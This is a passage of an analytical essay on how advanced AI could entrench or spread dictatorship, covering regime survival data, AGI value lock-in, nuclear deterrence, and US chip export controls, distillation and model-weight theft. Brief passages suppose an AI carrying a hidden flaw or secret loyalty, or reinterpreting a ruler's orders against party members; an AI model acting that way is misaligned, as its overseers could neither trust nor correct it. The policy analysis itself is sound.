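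By the World Bank's measure, nearly 800 million Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center interviewed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. In 2016, 93 percent were satisfied with the central government, but only about 70 percent were satisfied with their township government. Respondents were evidently willing to criticise some officials, which is a reason to think that their praise for Beijing was not all due to fear, although criticising a township government is also much safer.

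Chinese dissidents have answered these arguments for decades. In 1978 Wei Jingsheng, an electrician at the Beijing Zoo, put up a wall poster arguing that the government's plans to modernise agriculture, industry, defence and science would fail the people without a fifth modernisation, democracy. The following year he warned that Deng Xiaoping was becoming a dictator, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto with 303 initial signatories, called for elections, independent courts and an end to one-party rule. It described freedom, equality and human rights as universal values, and placed its demands within a century of Chinese attempts at constitutional government. Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, received an 11-year sentence and died in custody in 2017. In October 2022 Peng Lifa hung a banner from a Beijing bridge demanding votes instead of a supreme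 leader, and the police took him away.

These critics may not speak for most Chinese people. The critics' treatment makes it impossible to find out, because others can see what happens to people who publicly agree with them.

Hong Kong came closer than anywhere else under Beijing's rule to a free test of public opinion. After months of protests in 2019, officials there said a silent majority supported the government. In that November's district council elections, 71 percent of registered voters turned out, and pro-democracy candidates won about 85 percent of the seats. Hong Kong had long been freer than the mainland, so the result doesn't show how mainlanders would vote. In 2021 Beijing changed the territory's electoral rules so that only candidates whom officials judge to be "patriots" can stand.

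## How one ruler's control could last or spread abroad

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted 80 years. Communists ruled Russia for 74, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. A ruler with obedient AI could do great harm in much less time. The worst fears, though, are that his regime would last for centuries after his death or that he would gain power over other countries.

### How dictators lose power

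The people who remove a dictator are usually close to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

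A dictator's allies are much less dangerous to him once he has been in power for a long time. Svolik explains that they can restrain him only by threatening to replace him. Each time he takes a little more power, they have to decide whether to risk a rebellion that might fail. If they hesitate often enough, he becomes too strong for them to remove.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked at dictators since the Cold War who had ruled at least 20 years, excluding monarchs. Of these, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to revolts and only 10 percent fell to coups. A year after they left power, the same regime was still in place in 45 percent of cases, a new authoritarian regime had replaced it in 31 percent, and the country had become a democracy in 24 percent. Repression tended to ease over the next five years, however.

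How a ruler loses power affects the chance that democracy follows. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, democracy followed 45 percent of the revolts that toppled a leader between 1950 and 2012, but only 10 percent of the successful coups.

In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) compiled data on more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and found that regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low and growth was slow or negative. Poverty was strongly linked to breakdown through popular uprisings.

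To last for centuries, a regime needs a very low risk of collapse in any one year. In Kiflemariam and Knutsen's study, even regimes supported by ten or more social groups had a nearly 4 percent risk of collapse each year. At that rate, a regime has about a 13 percent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 100. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07 percent, nearly 60 times lower. AI would therefore have to remove almost every cause of collapse. A single remaining cause with a 1 percent annual risk would probably end the regime within a century.

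### Which of these dangers AI could remove

AI could protect a ruler most against coups, because a ruler with an AI army has fewer officers to fear. It could also make revolts less dangerous, because a ruler with AI police would depend less on elites agreeing to use repression. In the cases that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined, long-serving rulers who died in office had that agreement. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan, for example, had security forces who were willing to fire on protesters in Andijan in 2005, and he ruled until he died. By contrast, Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso lost several prominent loyalists and faced an army mutiny before protests forced him out in 2014.

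An economy run by AI could protect a regime from the slow growth that often precedes a collapse. Ordinary people might not get richer, since the ruler could keep the proceeds, but they would pose little threat to him if they couldn't organise a revolt.

AI is less certain to protect a ruler from foreign armies, because his enemies may have AI too. But nuclear weapons already provide much of that protection, and no foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state.

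Death is harder to avoid. Kim Il-sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans in the hope of living longer, according to 80,000 Hours. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up such research, or a ruler who wants his regime to outlast him could leave an AI in charge.

This would spare him a dangerous choice. Dictators often avoid naming a successor because the chosen person can start gathering supporters too early. Nazarbayev resigned as president in 2019, after 29 years, in favour of an ally, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and kept real power as head of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that job and arrested his former intelligence chief. An obedient AI could wait for the ruler to die without building a following of its own.

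### Caplan's estimate

Succession is also central to Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts from the chapter on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state that shuts out the world falls behind freer countries, but one that stays open exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their faith in the system. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no freer rivals.

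In his chapter, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He would lower the figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 percent if the number fell to one. He repeated the 5 percent estimate on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involved guesswork.

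80,000 Hours, which takes AI far more seriously than Caplan did, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Nobody can check either number against experience. The most informative part of Caplan's estimate may be that he put the risk 250 times higher in a world of one country than in a world of many. In his view, a regime's chance of lasting depends mostly on whether it can get rid of its rivals.

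### Preserving a ruler's values after his death

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how AI could preserve a regime's values for a very long time. The regime would have to store them, copy them without mistakes and enforce them.

Writing the values down would not be enough, because people reinterpret texts. In 1896, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it ruled that the same words forbade segregation in schools. An AGI could instead work out how the ruler would judge a new case by learning from thousands of his decisions or, if the technology ever allowed, by consulting a digital copy of his brain.

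Copying an AI is the easiest part, because computers can detect and repair errors in stored data. Suppose a regime keeps several copies of a file, each with a 1 percent chance of damage every year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. With five copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about one in 100,000. With 11 copies, it is about one in two billion, so the file would very probably survive a million years. An AI that learned from experience might still develop new values, but the regime could regularly compare it with the stored original or restart it from that version.

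Enforcement is the most demanding part, because AI systems would have to run the army, the police and the economy, and stop anyone from building a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumes an institution whose military and economic power nobody can challenge.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had pointed readers to informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write the fuller report.

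*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, focuses more on the first few years after AI begins to speed up research. They expect people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings have. Some chances to influence these decisions would close early. For example, an agreement to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will have the most. So a ruler could have a lasting influence without a long-term plan, just by being in charge when these decisions are made.

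### Why lock-in might fail

A ruler could give the AI the wrong instructions. He can't foresee every situation it will face after his death, and error correction would preserve any mistakes in his instructions along with the rest. For example, an AI told to keep the party in power might decide that the party's own members were the greatest threat to its rule. The ruler could correct such mistakes while he lived, but nobody would have the authority to correct them afterwards. Consulting a copy of his mind would help only if the copy understood a world the ruler had never seen.

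The ruler might also change his mind. Lock-in requires him to make his present wishes binding, and dictators who are reluctant even to name an heir may not want to bind themselves. As long as he can give the AI new orders, his regime can change when his opinions do. But he could keep that freedom all his life and have the AI make his last instructions permanent when he dies.

The AI itself could fail. The calculation about copies holds only if they go wrong independently, but if the original AI had a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty, every copy would have it too. A test that missed the problem once would probably keep missing it. The regime might then last a very long time without serving anyone's values, even the ruler's.

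These objections make it seem unlikely that AGI alone would lock in a regime perfectly for millions of years. They are much weaker against a regime that lasts 200 years, which could survive many mistakes and still outlast everyone alive when it began.

### From a lead in AI to power over other countries

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world. In this scenario, the project uses its AGI to do AI research, which soon produces superintelligence. The project can then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative and expects the outcome to depend on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how much the project still needs from outsiders.

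MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will speed up research. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount humans can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade once AI rivals human researchers.

This would make a short lead much more valuable. At ten times the normal pace, a country that reached AGI six months before its rival would gain five years' worth of progress. If both then advanced at the same speed, the gap would remain. But progress would be slower in fields that need expensive experiments, and the rival could catch up sooner by stealing the model.

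A five-year technological lead may not be enough to dominate another country. In the 1991 Gulf War, which 80,000 Hours cites as an example of overwhelming technological advantage, much of Iraq's equipment was based on Soviet designs from the 1950s to the 1970s, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The comparison would fit better if the lead were longer or progress were faster.

Critics argue that talk of "a lead in AI" hides the most important questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would let projects linked to the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. One country could have the best model while another had better robots or used AI in more of its factories. A lead matters if it lets one side do something to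 the other that the other can't prevent, and if it lasts long enough to use.

An attacker whose AI found unknown weaknesses in an enemy's power grid and weapons could do great damage in a cyberattack, but using each weakness would often reveal it. The Stuxnet computer worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. To gain lasting control, an attacker would have to disable a great deal at once and then follow up with something else, such as an invasion.

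Bauschard points out that drones also need minerals, factories, energy and people who can get them to the battlefield. This is a good reason to doubt that the best model alone would let anyone dominate the world, but it is less reassuring about China than about the United States. China accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If China gained a lead in AI, it would already have many of the factories it needed to turn that lead into weapons.

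Alliances favour the democracies. The United States has more than 30 treaty allies, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, whereas China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea. Other countries could also act together against a leader they feared. Forethought suggests they might threaten war, or refuse to supply essential chipmaking parts, unless the leader shared its model. They would have to act before the leader could manage without them.

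The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe or from building its own bomb, partly because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and partly because American leaders were unwilling to start a war to preserve their advantage. A dictator with advanced AI might be more willing to start one, and copying software is much faster than building bombs.

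### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to conquest. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack can make the attack pointless, however good the attacker's AI is. Several countries therefore hide some of their missiles. Britain and France each always keep at least one missile submarine at sea.

An attacker would have to find and destroy these nuclear weapons, shoot down the missiles that survived, or stop the launch order from getting through. AI could help with all three. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could search satellite images for mobile launchers, or pick out the faint sound of a submarine from ocean noise.

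The attacker would need to be almost perfect, though. Suppose a country has 200 warheads on separate launchers, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only about 13 percent, and on average two would survive, enough to destroy two cities. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

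This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once, so an advantage in hacking could be more dangerous than better missiles. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the attack on the real system, and would risk losing its own cities if it didn't work the first time. The defender could also respond by adding launchers, isolating its command system from other networks, or giving submarine commanders more authority to fire.

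Some of these responses would make an accidental war more likely. In a 2018 report for the research organisation RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that AI could undermine deterrence even if the AI didn't work very well. A government that merely feared losing its weapons might prepare to use them sooner. A government could feel the same fear if a rival came close to building AGI, and might attack to stop the project before it succeeded.

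Deterrence also does little against gradual pressure. No president is likely to start a nuclear war because another country's economy is growing too fast, or because its AI is persuading foreign politicians to cooperate. A ruler might gain a hold over friendly governments without giving anyone a good reason to attack, by supplying the AI systems that keep those governments in power and retaining the ability to switch the systems off. The Soviet Union had a similar hold over the communist governments of eastern Europe, most of which fell within months in 1989 once it was clear that Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to save them.

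### Several blocs that cannot conquer each other

If nuclear deterrence holds, the world could end up divided between several powers, each with advanced AI and none able to defeat the others. 80,000 Hours thinks taking over one great power and staying there may be the most likely way for a totalitarian government to shape the long-term future. A ruler who did this in China would control about 17 percent of humanity without invading another country.

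Free countries could do little to help people living under a nuclear-armed dictator. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, the United States did not intervene, partly because it feared a nuclear war. The same fear would deter other countries from intervening against the dictator, just as it would deter him from attacking them.

Freer countries would still cause the dictator trouble. East Germans could watch West German television and compare what they saw with their own lives, and about three million of them left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Caplan's low estimate for a world with many countries depends on this kind of comparison and on the need to learn from abroad.

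AI could weaken both pressures. A closed country used to fall behind because its scientists and officials needed foreign ideas and contacts. If AI did the research, it could read everything published abroad while the regime kept that material from its own citizens. The country could then be both isolated and technologically advanced, so Caplan's 0.1 percent estimate may be too low for a world with AGI.

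The situation would be worse if every bloc were repressive. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three superstates are always at war, but none can conquer the others, and their citizens are forbidden to meet foreigners. Nobody has a freer country to escape to or compare with their own. Such a world would have many of the disadvantages of a totalitarian world government, even without a single ruler.

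Rivalry would still make it harder for each ruler to lock in his values. He would have to keep replacing his AI models to avoid falling behind, whereas a ruler of the whole world could stop once he had one he trusted. Each new model could introduce a mistake or a secret loyalty, so the rulers might agree to stop improving AI, which would reduce the risk of an accident and make all their regimes more secure.

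## Keeping advanced AI out of authoritarian hands

China has excellent AI researchers and plenty of electricity, but it can't make enough advanced chips. American efforts to keep the most capable AI away from the Communist Party therefore concentrate on compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the export controls on chips are really about AI, not semiconductors. Chips are a convenient target because only a few factories can make the best ones, and they have to be physically shipped.

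### Choke points in the chip supply chain

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

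China is weak at each of these points. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use an older kind of machine, and its best process fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. For now, memory is an even tighter limit. If Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

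### What the United States has restricted

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship H100 with slower connections between chips, which kept it within the rules. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said developers could train models in ways that got around the slower connections. The government banned the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia switched to selling the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running them. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

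President Trump has both tightened and loosened these limits. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But permission to sell doesn't guarantee sales, because Beijing has been trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes.

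The United States also briefly planned to control the models themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced models, along with chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule's provisions, including the category for model weights.

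### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad, because American export law covered sales of chips but not remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asian datacenters, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. Nobody knew how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no caps on such rentals and no sign that cloud companies reported them to the US government.

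In October 2026 the Russian trade site ServerNews relayed a South China Morning Post report with an estimate that China would have remote use of computing power equal to one million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire output in 2026 to equal only 880,000 H100s.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold, while frontier training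 runs use tens of thousands.

Datacenters that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government thinks chips sent there may end up in China. American companies are exempt from this second requirement.

It is too early to know how well this will work. The rule applies only if the exporter knows who will use the chips, so a Chinese company could conceal its role by going through a local one. But access to rented chips is easier to revoke than access to smuggled ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a supplier can cut it off instantly, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

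### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's, which is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty that most favor Huawei, the figure is 6 percent. These percentages are based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider. Huawei partly compensates by connecting 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

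Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared individual datacenters for Epoch AI. They used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Huawei's.

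The two countries' total computing power is less unequal. The writer Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one (*America and China*, Freedom Frequency), and Parrack puts it at nine to one (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). One reason is that Nvidia sells some of its chips outside the United States. Another is that China has chip designers besides Huawei, as well as Nvidia chips that it bought legally, smuggled or rented.

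Wang estimates that American labs' models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* and Anthropic both put the lead at several months or more. These estimates can miss models that companies have not released to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025. They didn't, but they have stayed close with far less compute.

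### From a gap in compute to a gap in time

A simple calculation shows how long a shortage of compute delays a lab. Suppose a Chinese lab wants to match a model that an American lab has just trained, but has a seventh of the compute. It can catch up by waiting for better methods to make training cheaper and by getting more chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold a year. If the Chinese lab's compute also doubles every year, its effective compute grows eightfold a year. The delay in years is then log(gap) / log(8), which for a sevenfold gap is about 11 months.

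| American advantage in compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months |
| 6 times | 10 months |
| 12 times | 14 months |
| 25 times | 19 months |
| 64 times | 24 months |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote use, along with ending H200 sales, would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times to 12 times. In this example, each doubling adds only four months. By 2030, Rhodium Group expects an advantage of five to 17 times under strict controls, depending mostly on how many chips China can make, and three to five times under looser ones.

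Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted now against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. In the example, a 12-month lead requires an eightfold advantage, which is close to today's. A 24-month lead requires a 64-fold advantage, far more than Rhodium Group expects even under strict controls. A 12-month lead therefore looks plausible, but a 24-month lead would need more than a shortage of chips.

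The result depends on the assumptions, though. If the Chinese lab's compute did not grow, a 16-fold advantage would be enough for a 24-month delay. The delay would also be longer if Chinese labs couldn't use the improvements that American labs discover. Anthropic argues that finding better methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. The actual gap of six to nine months is shorter than the 11 months in the example, which may mean that Chinese labs are benefiting from distillation, or just that the example is too simple.

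A country's total compute also matters less than how much one lab can use. Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American companies split a sevenfold advantage equally, each would have only 1.75 times as much compute as a single Chinese project that used all of China's compute.

### Ways around the controls

Smuggling is the most direct way around export controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. If the chips were all Nvidia B300s, which Epoch AI prices at about $40,000 each, there would be at most about 60,000 of them. That many would have more computing power than the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Amodei argues that export controls were never likely to stop a lab from getting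 tens of thousands of chips, but could stop it from getting a million, because a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is much harder to hide.

Efficiency gains are harder to police. In early 2025, DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention by reporting that the final training run for its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. Many people concluded that chips no longer mattered much. Amodei replied that the model was roughly in line with the existing cost trend, and that American companies could use similar savings to train much stronger models with their larger supply of chips. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound within its limits. Efficiency helps a lagging lab reach a given level sooner, but it doesn't give the lab an advantage over a competitor with the same methods and more chips.

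China is also replacing foreign chips with its own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Chips described as "domestic" can still contain foreign parts, however. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

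In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The shortage may, for now, limit how much AI computing power China can supply to other authoritarian governments.

The American lead in compute may not last. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030, but *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the view that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after that, partly because it will have fewer problems supplying electricity. Amodei thought in early 2025 that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. If AGI takes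 much longer, export controls could end up helping China by giving its companies a reason to build a complete chip industry of their own.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another way around chip controls. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Chinese labs also publish many strong models, so a government with no AI industry can get a model only months behind the frontier and pay only for the computers to run it. Anthropic says Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would widen the gap between open models and the frontier.

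### Who gains from each policy

Strict controls hold back the Chinese competitors of Anthropic and other American labs, and may also leave more of Nvidia's chips for American buyers. But Nvidia loses a large market. In one quarter of 2025, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold no H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, and that keeping China dependent on American technology would be better.

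Huawei stands to gain from the controls because they keep its strongest competitor out of its home market. One of its executives has said Chinese firms have largely overcome the American restrictions. Rhodium Group considers a compromise that would let Chinese customers rent advanced chips, but only from American cloud companies, which would gain from the arrangement. The US government also has a financial interest in H200 sales through its 25 percent share.

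Chinese AI executives complain that they don't have enough chips, while Chinese officials and state media tend to call chip export controls futile. Both groups want the controls to end, so neither is impartial. Estimates from Epoch AI, which sells neither chips nor models, support the executives' claim of a shortage.

These interests also affect enforcement. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore datacenter company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*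 (2026). Megaspeed says it takes export law "extremely seriously", as quoted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of being a Chinese agent. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) says that he resigned, but that the resignation lasted only 11 days. Within days of the resignation, the government introduced the rule on remote use, and on 23 November it restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities. Whatever the truth about the executive, the investigation had by then been open for about two years.

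### Distillation

A lab distils a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The best questions have answers that are hard to produce but easy to copy, such as step-by-step solutions to difficult programming problems. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling another company's model against its terms of service.

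In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had said a year earlier that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Outsiders can't check either company's records, but Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that China's labs depend on.

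A lab that uses distillation to copy another lab's model still has to train a capable model of its own first. If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Distillation helps most with the later training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through problems or use tools.

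American companies can make distillation harder by verifying customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, and hiding the model's reasoning so that customers see only the final answer. Amodei has suggested a statistical test for whether one model was distilled from another, since distilled models often pick up the original's mannerisms. These measures can't stop distillation completely, because any useful answer can be used to train another model. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that unauthorized distillation is illegal, but Chinese courts would be unlikely to enforce an American law against a Chinese lab.

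### Stealing the weights

A spy who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once, which could wipe out a lead that took years to build. Weights have leaked before. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on an internet forum.

There is no well-documented public case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights, but related thefts have occurred. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and datacenters while he was working with Chinese technology companies. For about a year, he copied files into his own notes and uploaded them to a personal account, even though Google is one of the best-defended companies in the world.

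The best-known plan for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware before it is delivered, and proposed five levels of security according to the attackers that each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who spend modest effort on many targets
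3. criminal groups and malicious employees
4. routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

An attempt by China to steal an AGI would presumably be a highest-priority operation, so stopping it would require the fifth level of security. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not reach this level without a large investment and government help. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but did not claim it could stop a state that specifically targeted it.

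Some defences rely on the size of a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the system that holds the weights can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them all would take nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. Other measures include keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access to them, and encrypting the weights even while the model is running. But limits on data transfer don't protect the company's training methods, some of which a researcher could memorise.

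Chip controls would still be useful after a theft. If China had a seventh of the computing power, it could run about a seventh as many copies of the stolen model. That would seriously limit its ability to automate an economy or do research, but would constrain a hacking operation that needed only a few thousand copies much less.

### Controls on surveillance technology

Democracies have also tried to stop their companies from selling tools of repression. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the US Congress suspended exports of police equipment to China. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added hacking software and systems for monitoring internet traffic to its control list. Since 2021, European Union rules have allowed governments to require an export licence even for unlisted surveillance technology if a buyer might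 use it for internal repression.

The most relevant case for AI began in October 2019, when the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang. They included the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Hikvision's annual revenue nevertheless rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. The restrictions may have slowed its growth, but they didn't stop it.

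Such measures work better against companies that depend on Western suppliers and investors. The Israeli firm NSO Group, whose spyware governments had used against journalists and dissidents, ran into serious financial trouble around the time the United States restricted exports to it in 2021. But China's camera makers have a huge market at home and a government that wants them to succeed. They also sell to other authoritarian governments, so a Western company that refuses an order may lose it to a Chinese competitor. There seems to be no good evidence that these measures have reduced repression, although they may keep companies in democracies from taking part in it.

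### How little AI repression may need

Even perfect controls on frontier AI would leave authoritarian governments with the models they already have. Suppose a government wanted an AI to read every private message in a country of 1.4 billion people. If each person sent 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each, the AI would have to read 2.1 trillion tokens a day. A small open-weight model with eight billion parameters performs about 16 billion calculations per token, and an H100 chip running at roughly a third of its top speed can do 300 trillion calculations a second. By this rough estimate, about 1,300 H100s would be enough.

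That is less than 2 percent of the computing power at Huawei's Inner Mongolian site. Even if the calculation were ten times too low, the government would need less than a fifth of the site. A country with ten million people would need about ten chips, and export controls could not realistically keep so few from it. The small model would make many mistakes, but the government could use a stronger one to check the messages the small model flagged.

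Reading people's messages is one of the easier tasks for AI. Replacing the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on would take a far more capable AI, and denying him access to the technology could delay that. But he would only need an AI good enough to control his own subjects, and it would work just as well against them even if another country had a better one.

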